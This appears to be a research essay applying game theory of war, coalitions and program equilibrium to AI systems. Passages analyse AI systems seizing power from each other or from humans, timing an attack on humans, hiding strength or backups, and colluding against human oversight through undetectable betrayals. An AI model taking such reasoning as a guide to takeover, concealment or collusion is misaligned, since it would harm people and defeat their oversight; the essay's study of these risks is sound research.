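The rising party may seize power once it is strong, or the declining party may attack first while it still can. In Fearon's model, only the declining party attacks. The rising party would rather demand better terms than fight a war. The declining party attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states would not go to war, because peace lets their relative power increase. They give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as examples of weak and rising states that did go to war.

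A might still prefer seizure to any settlement if it had to spend heavily on guarding against an armed B. Powell describes a separate cause of war in which the long-run cost of deterring an opponent exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. Suppose A would win with probability 0.95 at a cost of 0.1, and has to spend a fifth of all output on guarding against B. Fighting would be worth 0.85 to A, while peace would be worth only 0.8 even if B gave up its entire share. A may also attack because, as in the previous section, it expects to gain more from a seizure than from its share.

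Precautions against one of these dangers can worsen the other. Disarming B would prevent a first strike but make a seizure easier. Weapons that let B strike hard today but would be useless next year raise *w* without raising *w′*, so they make B more likely to attack now. Defences that will still work after A has grown help with both dangers, because they raise B's later chance of winning. Fearon points out that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack now.

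More openness would not solve this. The parties in Fearon's model have no private information and understand each other's motives perfectly. If A honestly showed B a forecast in which *w′* was 0.2, B would have more reason to attack. Powell sees something similar in the lead-up to Britain's war with Germany in 1939. War became more likely as Britain grew more confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

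A first-strike advantage adds to the danger. In Fearon's analysis, no peace is self-enforcing if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's costs are 0.1, the increase must exceed 0.2. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have held extreme views about it, they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever they agreed. He considers fear of decline a more common cause, but doubts that it alone produced the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

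### When both sides foresee the date

Cooperation can fail long before A is strong enough to seize everything. Suppose both systems know that A will reach that point at the start of year 10. Until then, B decides each year whether to pool its resources, and A then decides whether to share, with the payoffs of the opening game. In year 9, A has no reason to share, because it will take everything the next year however it behaves now. It would keep the whole output and get 5, so B doesn't pool. Cooperation then unravels back to the first year, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. The same happens if A's strength comes from the pooling itself and A becomes able to seize everything after nine years of joint work.

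Uncertainty about when A will be able to seize everything can restore cooperation. Suppose each year of pooling carries a chance *h* that A will be able to do so by the next year. With a weight of 0.9, A would still share as long as *h* was below about 44%, since 0.9 × (1 − *h*) would be at least 0.5. A would have another reason to share if cheating ended the joint work its growth depended on.

B is harder to satisfy. If it pools, it gets 3 a year until A seizes power and nothing afterwards. If it stays out and A stops growing as a result, it gets 1 a year indefinitely. B does better by pooling only if *h* is below about 22% with a weight of 0.9, or about 2% with a weight of 0.99. If A would grow just as fast without B, staying out would not protect B, and B might as well pool while A is still sharing.

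Assuming a steady risk simplifies the calculation but may be unrealistic. If both systems foresaw that the yearly risk would rise above B's limit in year 8 and stay there, B would withdraw in year 8. Year 7 would then be the last year of cooperation, and the unravelling would start again from there.

A will probably also know more about the date than B does. If A knows the date is close, it has little reason to keep honouring small obligations. B might therefore take even a minor breach as a sign that A is about to seize power, and an accidental breach could set off a first strike.

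### How fast power could shift between AI systems

Whether these results matter for AI depends on how quickly one system's chance of defeating another could change. Software improvements could change it quickly, because a system that finds a better method can apply it to every copy of itself at once. Copying also lets a system expand as fast as it can find hardware. If A can also copy B's skills, B can lose its value as a partner and its chance of winning at the same time.

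Physical construction is slower, so B's decline may take years if A must build new factories, power stations or robots before its better designs are useful in a conflict. A can then compensate B as the decline happens. Large expected losses from fighting also help, because the parties gain more by avoiding it. But this depends on the losses still expected after the shift, when a much stronger A might win with little damage and so have less reason to pay B for peace.

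Power shifts only if one side gains on the other. Two AI systems could both become far more capable every year without changing either one's chance of winning. The system that was behind might preserve the balance by quickly copying the leader's methods.

A second system might also survive by preparing its defences in time. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study two AI systems that develop one after the other. The leader attacks as soon as it can, and the follower tries to get its defences ready first. The leader wins if preparing its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defence preparation combined. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare on average, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 15 days, the leader has about a 0.3% chance of winning under the modest uncertainties they assume. If the attack takes 6 days and the lag is 60 days, the leader is almost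 certain to win.

How long the systems take to become powerful doesn't affect this result, as long as both take the same time. Rapid growth helps the leader only if it also makes the follower's lag longer than the time needed for an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect attacking to be quicker than defending, and the lag to be longer than the attack time. They draw on computer security research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though the balance may tilt towards defenders as investment grows. Their model assumes that the leader wants to attack whenever it can, so it leaves out losses from fighting and the possibility of a settlement. Its result is therefore best taken as an estimate of whether the leader could win, rather than whether it would gain by attacking.

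### Power shifts between AI systems and humans

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between AI systems and humans. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He excludes much stronger systems because they could defeat humans with few losses. He argues that humans could not trust the systems he considers to keep a bargain made today, because those systems would probably become much more powerful. Humans might attack while they still could, or the AI systems might expect this and strike first.

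He gives three reasons to expect such a shift. Language models become predictably more accurate as developers train them on more data with more computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, with larger models doing tasks that smaller ones could not. AI systems might also improve AI systems, with each advance speeding up the next. He regards sudden shifts as especially dangerous and cites historical cases linked to a higher risk of war, including Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

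The evidence about AI is indirect. Predictable improvement would favour peace if it gradually changed the chance of winning, and a sudden improvement on a test need not bring a sudden change in military strength. Goldstein says there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of victory. His argument also applies only partly to a conflict between two AI systems, because A and B could advance together, whereas humans may stand still while AI systems advance.

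AI development may also shift power between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Fearon's two causes of war, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. This shift in power would come from what a state's AI could do for it, regardless of the AI's own goals.

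### Agreed limits on growth

If B would attack because A is growing too fast, A can gain by slowing down. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer some of it, since this can prevent an attack. He sees an example in the European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains. Goldstein likewise proposes limiting both the growth of AI capabilities and the ability of AI systems to improve one another.

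A could also break a promise to limit its growth, but B could respond to that breach while it still has a good chance of winning. If A instead broke a promise to share after becoming dominant, B could do little about it. For a growth limit to work, B has to notice the breach and act before A can complete the shift in power. Suppose A would need a year of forbidden building to push B's chance of winning below 0.43. If B inspects every six months and needs three months to respond, it has time. A software change that had the same effect within two weeks would leave B too little time to notice and respond.

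More frequent inspections would let B catch a breach earlier, but they would not let A safely grow faster. In the earlier example, where A sets the terms, B would tolerate a fall in its chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.43 in one year. If the shift came in monthly steps, with the same patience over the year, B would tolerate a fall of only about 0.005 in the first month, which is about the same pace.

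The parties would also have to agree on what to measure. They could count data centres, chips and power stations fairly easily, but a better training method might leave no outward sign. A limit on hardware alone could therefore fail if A found a way to do much more with the same machines. Reading each other's code might reveal some of these improvements.

Limits on growth make A and B give up the output that faster growth would have produced, which can be a large loss. They could instead both grow and keep the balance between them roughly constant. Whenever A improved its software, it could give B a copy, which would take few resources to make. A would still have to convince B that the copy was complete and that A had not sabotaged it.

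Goldstein thinks compromise would be difficult here. Humans who let an AI system improve itself a little also accept a small shift in power, and a system that accepts an off-switch becomes less powerful. Fearon's model of gradual concessions gives some reason for hope, since a small shift need not lead to war if the parties can adjust the terms as it happens. A more important concern is that a limited right to improve might not stay limited, because a system that had improved itself once might be better at doing it again.

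The agreement should not leave B facing a sudden loss of power when it ends. If both systems know that the limit expires in ten years and that A could take over soon afterwards, B has the same reason to attack just before it expires as it would have had without the agreement. To avoid this, the limit would have to last indefinitely, or relax slowly enough for B to build defences that could survive A's later growth.

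## Coalitions of three or more AI systems

With only two systems, a weaker B could hold back a stronger A by being useful to it or by threatening to damage it. With a third system, A may also have reason to preserve B because B protects it from the third, even if B produces nothing A can use. This mutual protection makes the systems interdependent, since each would lose its safety if one of the others were gone.

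### How three systems can protect each other

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this kind of protection in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Their subject was juntas and similar governments, where no court or constitution stops some members of the ruling group from eliminating others. In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and a group can eliminate everyone else if it holds more than half of the total. Each member wants as large a share of power as possible, and those who are eliminated get nothing. No promise is binding, so members plan ahead knowing that those who have just removed someone together may turn on each other next.

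Suppose that A has a power of 3, B has 4 and a third system, C, has 5. Power could stand for the amount of hardware each system controls. Any two of them together can defeat the third.

| Attackers | Their power | Target | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | C (5) | B removes A |
| A and C | 8 | B (4) | C removes A |
| B and C | 9 | A (3) | C removes B |

If two of the three systems removed the third, the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker member of each pair refuses to take part. For example, A leaves C alone because C's presence keeps B from removing A. All three systems survive without any of them having made a promise.

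Adding a fourth system, D, with a power of 6 brings the total to 18. A, B and C hold 12 of it, so together they can remove D. They can do so safely because removing D returns them to the three-way balance. A's share of power rises from a sixth to a quarter, and B and C gain in proportion. Other groups of three would be stable too, such as B, C and D. But A, B and C each get their largest share in the stable group with the least total power, so they prefer to remove D because it is the strongest. If D had a power of 4.5, then A, B and D would be the weakest stable group, and they would remove C instead.

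If three systems have powers of 3, 4 and 10, the strongest can defeat the other two combined and ends up alone. But our original three systems have a total power of 12, so together they could safely remove a system with a power of 10.

In a later paper, Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the economist Gordon Tullock's argument that failed and successful plots would gradually reduce a junta to one man. The example of 3, 4 and 5 shows how that process can stop earlier if the members look far enough ahead to see who would be removed next.

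### How easily the balance breaks

Three systems stay in balance only while the strongest has less power than the other two combined. If C's power grew from 5 to 8, it could remove both A and B. A and B might foresee this and still fail to prevent it. Together they could remove C while its power was still 5, but B would then remove A. Since A is removed either way, it has no reason to help B unless B can bind itself to spare A. This is the two-party problem of a declining side and a rising side, except that the declining side has to act as a coalition.

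The number of systems also matters. Suppose they all have nearly equal power. Three can protect each other, but if there are four, three of them can remove the fourth and remain safe. Five or six would also shrink to three, since some group of three would hold more than half the power. Seven would all survive, because three of them are too weak to defeat the other four, and any larger group would break up after winning, so some of its members would refuse to join. If an accident then destroyed one of the seven, the other six would shrink to three.

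Better defences can make the weakest system less safe. Suppose A, B and C again have powers of 3, 4 and 5, but attackers now need more than 60% of the total power to win. B and C together have 75%, so they can remove A. C would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to remove B. B therefore joins the attack, since it no longer risks being removed next. When attacking was easier, C could have removed B once A was gone, so B needed A for protection and A was safe.

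These results assume that power is fixed, that everyone knows how much each system has, and that a defeated system disappears completely. If A and B could instead cut C's power from 5 to 2, C could still help protect A from B, because together they would have 5 against B's 4. A's share would rise from 25% to 33%, and B's from 33% to 44%. B and C could later weaken A in the same way. Mutual protection may therefore keep a system alive without protecting most of what it owns.

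### Alliances, trade and war between states

Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, reached a less hopeful result about mutual protection. In their model, a country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's allies that haven't joined the attack can defend it. The attackers win if their strength exceeds the defenders' strength multiplied by a factor for the advantage of defence. A set of alliances is stable if nobody can successfully attack a country, no new alliance between two countries would make such an attack possible, and no country could safely drop an alliance. The last condition matters because maintaining an alliance takes resources.

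They proved that without trade, no set of alliances among three or more countries is stable. The only stable arrangement is to have no alliances, and this requires that even the weakest country can withstand the two strongest attacking together.

The proof relies on an ally's ability to change sides. Suppose A keeps an alliance with B because it needs B's help to survive an attack by a group led by C. B could ally with C instead. A would lose B's help and face B's forces as well, so the attack would succeed and B would share in the gains. But if A could survive without B's help, it would save resources by dropping the alliance.

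This seems to contradict the example of 3, 4 and 5, but the two models differ in how far ahead the parties look. In Jackson and Nei's model, a country joins any attack that it expects to win and profit from, without considering whether its partner will attack it next. Jackson and Nei discuss earlier work on collective security, in which countries stay at peace because all of them would punish an aggressor. They consider such a peace weak because each country must trust the others to resist the temptation to join an attack and to carry out the punishments.

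AI systems might plan further ahead than governments do, which would favour the more hopeful model. But A would also have to know that B plans ahead. If A suspected that B and C would attack it without thinking about what came next, A might do better by joining one of them and attacking the other first.

Trade changes Jackson and Nei's result in two ways. It gives countries a reason to keep alliances that they don't currently need for defence, so each has more potential defenders. It also makes a country less willing to attack a partner whose trade it would lose. They showed this for countries of equal strength that each do best with the same number of trading partners. If the lost trade outweighs the spoils of attacking a partner, and each country has five partners, peace is stable as long as attackers need at least 1.5 times the defenders' strength to win. With ten partners each, peace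 is stable even if attackers need only about 1.2 times the defenders' strength.

Peace can be stable even when the spoils are large, but it then depends on the pattern of alliances. A closed bloc where all members are allied with each other does not protect them, because all of a country's partners could combine against it. If each country has ten partners and no two countries share more than one partner, peace is stable once attackers need about 1.4 times the defenders' strength to win.

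Their historical data broadly fit the theory. Between 1820 and 1959 there was about one war a year for every 1,800 pairs of countries, compared with one for every 20,000 pairs between 1960 and 2000. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from 70% in the earlier period to 95% in the later one. Trade also grew greatly after the Second World War.

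The total volume of trade is a poor guide to peace. Exports made up 12% of world output in 1913, just before the First World War, and did not reach that share again until 1973, according to Pacific Standard's *War and Peace … and International Trade*. The number of trading partners fits the history better. The average country had about three in 1870 and later had between 17 and 34, depending on what counts as a partner.

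Jackson and Nei also compared pairs of nearby countries between 1950 and 2000 and found that pairs that traded more were less likely to be at war. Because war reduces trade, they repeated the comparison using only the first year of each war. The link became weaker, and it was not statistically significant once they accounted for repeated observations of the same pairs. Countries that traded more with their allies were also at war less often, but this link lost significance when they controlled for lasting differences between countries, which left them with a much smaller sample.

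Jackson and Nei warn that none of this proves that trade caused the peace. Incomes rose over the same period, more countries became democracies, and some acquired nuclear weapons. Studies also disagree about the effect of trade. *Militarism and globalization* lists some that found it inhibited conflict and others that found it sometimes worsened rivalries between major powers. A study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which Jackson and Nei cite, suggests one reason for the disagreement. Two countries that traded more with each other were less likely to enter a military dispute, but a country that traded more with everyone else was more likely to fight any one partner. An AI system with many suppliers would similarly lose less by attacking one of them.

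The history therefore somewhat supports the idea that many overlapping ties can help keep the peace. But we can't tell from it how strong the ties between AI systems would have to be, and states differ from AI systems in ways that matter to both models.

### Systems that can copy themselves, merge or hide their strength

States often struggle to use what they conquer, but an AI system could copy itself onto captured hardware and put it to work much sooner. This could undo the protection that A, B and C give each other. Suppose A and B defeat C, and A takes 3 of its 5 units of power while B takes 2. Each then has 6, so neither can remove the other. Both are better off than if they had left C alone, and A no longer needs a protector. B might try to take more than 2 units during the fight, so A would join only if it expected to capture and hold its share.

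Copying could also make it harder to eliminate a system for good. C could hide backups of itself in places A and B do not know about. A backup without hardware has no power, but it might regain some later, perhaps with help from whichever winner felt threatened by the other. This would make attacking C less rewarding, but C would also have less to fear from losing and might take more risks.

A and B could safely remove C if they were copies with a shared goal, if they could bind themselves not to attack each other, or if they merged into one system. Their combined power of 7 would beat C's 5, and neither would be at risk from the other afterward. An enforcement mechanism that works for two systems but not for a third can therefore end a peace that would have held among all three without it. C would have reason to object to any such arrangement or to insist on joining it.

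Even a small amount of hidden strength is dangerous. Suppose that A secretly has a power of 4.5, while B still believes that A has 3. Each expects to defeat the other once they have removed C, so both agree to attack C. The balance among the three depends on the weaker member of each pair knowing that it is weaker, and a modest error can make it think it is the stronger one.

Systems would also have a motive to create such errors. D became a target because it was the strongest of four, and it would have been safe with a power of 4.5. A system in D's position could give up some of its hardware, but it would do better to hide that hardware and appear weaker. The others would then have to allow for hidden reserves when deciding whom to trust. Inspection could help, but proof of which system is strongest could also help the others choose a target.

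Jackson and Nei's results might be more encouraging when applied to AI systems. In their model, trade helps partly because it gives countries a reason to keep alliances they would otherwise drop to save resources. AI systems might use almost no resources to maintain alliances, since they could easily exchange information and coordinate their defences. If alliances took no resources to maintain, these systems would not need trade as a reason to keep the ones they might need later. They would still need enough of an advantage in defence, and a pattern of alliances in which few partners could combine against any one of them. Trade also discourages attacks on partners because the attacker would lose the trade, but this loss would shrink if the attacker could copy the partner's skills.

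### One dominant system or several

People disagree about whether there will be several powerful AI systems. One argument that a single system will dominate is that the first to become capable enough will attack before others can defend themselves. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of such an attack, the outcome depends partly on how far the follower lags behind the leader. The lag will probably be shorter if many companies are developing similar systems, but it could be long if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

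If a system does not know whether it is the leader, it would have more reason to defend itself, because a more advanced rival might already exist and could destroy it while it prepares an attack. Having more rivals also discourages attack, because an attacker has to divide its resources among more targets and becomes dominant only if it defeats all of them.

Each additional rival can make an attacker much less likely to defeat them all. If an attacker had a 90% chance of defeating each rival, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 59% chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten. But the outcomes might not be independent. If the rivals ran on the same chips or used the same software, one undiscovered flaw could let the attacker defeat all of them at once, so ten rivals might be little harder to defeat than one.

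Whether a system attacks also depends on what happens to it if the attack fails. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's analysis, if a failed attack leaves a system no worse off than not attacking, it will attack whenever it has any chance of success. They suggest that other systems could punish a failed attacker by refusing to trade with it. Other systems might also help the target. In the coalition model, C has a reason to help B resist A if C could not resist A alone after B was gone. If C could resist A alone, or expected a share of the spoils, it might stay out or join the attack.

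A world that starts with several systems could still end with one. Surviving the leader's first attack does not protect a system from later coalitions, and uneven growth could eventually give one system more power than all the others combined. The models do not support the claim that competition always ends in a single winner, or that having many systems is enough to prevent this. Several systems could last a long time if they grew at similar rates, had good defences and did not share weaknesses.

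Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several systems would be safer for humans than one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single dominant system would then give humans a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas about a tenth of a large population of systems would side with humans. They acknowledge that lasting wars between the systems could also harm humans. The friendly tenth also might not survive. In the coalition model, ten systems of nearly equal power would shrink to seven, and the three that the others removed could include the only friendly one.

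### Whether rival AI systems threaten each other as much as humans

Some people who doubt that AI systems would cooperate against humans argue that the systems would be just as great a threat to one another as to humans. A system that wanted to use all available resources to prove theorems could not get what it wanted if another system used them all to build telescopes. Even a new version of the same system could be a rival if its developers had changed its goals. On this view, a system that waits to grow stronger also gives more rivals time to appear.

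The number of AI systems could affect when one of them attacks humans. Suppose there are two systems, and each would have a 10% chance of taking power from humans now. If a system that succeeded then had to fight the other at equal odds, each system's overall chance would be 5%. Suppose a system's chance against humans would rise to 20% next year. If there were three equally matched systems by then, its overall chance would be 6.7%, so it would wait. If there were five, its overall chance would be 4%, so it would do better to attack now, though it would probably fail. A system that was growing slowly might therefore attack early, and humans might see failed attempts before facing a more capable attacker.

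This argument assumes the systems would fight until one had everything. They might divide the resources instead, since fighting would destroy some of what they both want. Their goals might also be limited, so each could get most of what it wanted from a modest share. A rival with opposed goals can still be valuable as protection, as C is to A.

The argument is more convincing about goals than about danger. An AI system's goals could conflict as sharply with another AI system's as with humans', but the danger each poses depends on what they can do to it. Other AI systems might compete with it for the same chips and electricity and act as quickly as it does. Humans can, for now, switch systems off or retrain them. Humans' survival could also help protect a weaker AI system from a stronger one, but only while humans had enough power to affect the outcome of a fight.

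## Commitment by mutual inspection

In a repeated game, B can punish A only after A has cheated, and once A has seized power, B cannot punish it at all. Inspection could let B respond earlier. If B could read the software that will decide what A does, it could check whether A would share, and hand over factories only if it would. A would then have a reason to be a system that shares, even if it was sure to win any later fight and expected no further dealings with B. This works only if the software B reads determines what A does later.

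### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing directly whether to cooperate. Each program receives the other's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". This is possible because a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

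Suppose that A and B both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two files match, so both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3 under the payoffs from the opening game. If A replaced its program with any other, the files would no longer match and B's program would defect. A would then get 1 if its new program defected and 0 if it cooperated. Both are worse than 3, so A has no reason to switch, and neither does B. This makes the two programs a program equilibrium.

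A and B are as selfish here as in the ordinary game. Cooperation is stable because A's choice of program affects what B's program does, whereas in the ordinary game A can defect without changing B's move.

In the story of the theorems and the telescopes, B decides whether to pool before A decides whether to share, so only A's program has to be readable. B would pool only if that program shares. A would submit a program that shares, because it gets 3 if B pools and 1 if B stays out. Inspection has to be mutual when both systems act at the same time or when each could betray the other.

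Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome the players can reach can be a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, the programs could have B always cooperate and A cooperate half the time, which would give A 4 and B 1.5 on average. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching if both programs always defect. Inspection can therefore make a bargain binding, but A and B still have to agree on which one.

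Requiring identical programs makes cooperation fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, gave two examples when interviewed in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). One program might contain an extra space, or one player might write the same rule in another order, as "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise, cooperate". In both cases the files differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), changing a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, would also break cooperation.

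A and B could avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but systems that had never been in contact could not. Accepting a looser match can be dangerous. Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

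*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposed programs that examine what the other program would do rather than how it is written. The simplest example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the mathematics it uses proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so an opponent cannot get more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

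When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the reasoning seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. It says that when a system of mathematics can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can also prove the statement itself.

Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find that proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, making the statement true. We can establish this just by reading the two programs, without knowing whether a proof exists. By Löb's theorem, a proof does exist, so both programs find it and cooperate. The same reasoning does not lead them to defect, because neither program searches for a proof of defection.

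This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages, and to some extent if they use different systems of mathematics. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, so they designed a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. A system that promised to share no matter what would therefore get nothing from a partner like PrudentBot.

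A program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, so its search has to stop at some maximum proof length. Two such programs still cooperate if the maximum is large enough, but even this limited search is far too large to run in practice. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore works out what such programs do by proving theorems about them and checking the proofs with proof-verification software.

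One of their theorems shows how much a program's default move matters. It pairs a program that defects unless it can prove its opponent will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while the second cooperates. The first gets a payoff of 5 and the second gets 0, however long the two are allowed to search for proofs.

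Caution can also prevent cooperation that would have been safe. Some programs cooperate only if they search for a reason to defect and find none. Proving that this search failed can take longer than the search itself, so a cautious program might reach its limit on proof length before it could show that such an opponent was harmless. Whether this happens in some of the cases Duclaux and colleagues studied depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

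### Cooperation by simulation

If A is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. B could instead run a copy of A and see what it does. But if A also runs a copy of B, each simulation starts another and neither program ever reaches a decision.

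In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) kept the programs from simulating each other forever by adding some randomness. With a small probability *e*, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If A and B both submit this program, A's may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on, until one cooperates without simulating. Every program before it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. With *e* at 0.1, the chain is ten programs long on average.

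An opponent that always defects gets 5 when Oesterheld's program cooperates outright and 1 when the program copies its defection. On average it gets

5*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 4*e*.

When *e* is 0.1, this is 1.4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Always defecting yields no more than cooperating as long as *e* is at most 0.5.

An opponent that randomises can do slightly better. If *e* is 0.5, a program that cooperates half the time gets 3.125. No opponent can get more than 3 if *e* is at most 1/3.

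These limits match the ones for tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Oesterheld notes that his program resembles tit-for-tat, since both start by cooperating and then copy the opponent. The chain of simulations is like a repeated game that exists only inside the programs, with the chance of another simulation, 1 − *e*, replacing the weight on the next round. Tit-for-tat needed that weight to be at least two in three, which corresponds to an *e* of at most one in three. Unlike tit-for-tat, the program can respond to a betrayal before it happens, so B does not have to survive one first.

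If three players use this approach, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those might simulate two more. With *e* at 0.1, each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so their number would tend to grow without limit.

Programs based on proof and programs based on simulation can cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that Oesterheld's own program cooperates with FairBot and with a version of PrudentBot that accepts a high probability, rather than certainty, that its opponent would punish a defector. That version would defect if it required a probability above 1 − *e*, because Oesterheld's program sometimes cooperates with defectors. None of these programs cooperates with the one that demands an exact copy of itself. A and B would therefore not need to agree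 on a method in advance, as long as neither insisted on identical code.

### Experiments with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs of this kind. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. To keep the models from guessing from names and comments, the researchers also tested versions of the code without comments or descriptive class names, and versions in which meaningless strings replaced all the names.

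The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time without the comments and class names and 84.2% of the time with all names scrambled. Several weaker models did much better when told to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. A more serious limitation is that none of the strategies was written to fool the model reading it. If a model misjudges 12% of ordinary programs, an opponent that knows which kinds it misjudges could submit one of those every time.

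In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both models wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and before writing a new one, each model could see its opponent's previous program and the earlier results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. They used two games: the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins, sometimes at the other's expense.

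Some models were told only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified the strategies. The cooperative models mostly wrote defences against their opponent's last program, and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive models tried to exploit weaknesses most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote code designed to mislead. They took some points from the cooperative models but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

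The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. Cooperation at the end of a match therefore depended more on repeated play than on inspection. These results are poor evidence about seizures of power, because a model that lost points at one stage could write a better program for the next.

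Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful types became more common. In these simulations, inspection was compatible with cooperation but did not guarantee it. In the coin game, the models told only to maximise their payoff always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on all cooperative or all deceptive models, depending on its initial mix.

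### Betrayals that leave no trace

The programs described so far can read everything about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that see only part of this information. In their model, a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player wants. If both players have them, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

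This is because B's program can react only to what B sees. If A can switch from sharing to seizing without changing what B sees, B's program will do the same thing in both cases, so A loses nothing by switching.

The theorem covers two players who choose from the same finite set of programs, which both know. Every program must finish and produce a definite move, and what a player sees must depend only on the program its opponent submitted. The theorem covers only equilibria in which each player picks one program instead of choosing at random. It assumes that both players can deviate undetected, but in the prisoner's dilemma one such player is enough to prevent cooperation. If only A could hide a betrayal, A would defect, and B would foresee this and defect too.

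Partial information can still help if it reveals some betrayals. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma. With few exceptions, letting the programs learn more about each other made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and produced more of it in simulated populations. They see this as a problem because their concern is AI systems that collude against human oversight.

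How much B has to detect depends on what A could gain. Suppose B has a chance *d* of discovering a planned betrayal before it pools, in which case it stays out and A gets 1. If B misses it, A gets a prize *V*. A does at least as well by sharing, which gives it 3, when

*d* ≥ (*V* − 3)/(*V* − 1).

| A's prize if B misses the betrayal (*V*) | Lowest chance of detection that deters A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
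| 21 | 90% |
| 201 | 99% |

An inspection good enough for ordinary trade could therefore be useless against a seizure of power, where a system may gain hundreds of times more than it would by sharing.

### Reading a neural network

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. This makes it hard for one network to inspect another. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that feeding all of one network's numbers into another would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and that the numbers have no clear meaning on their own, since different sets can produce the same behaviour.

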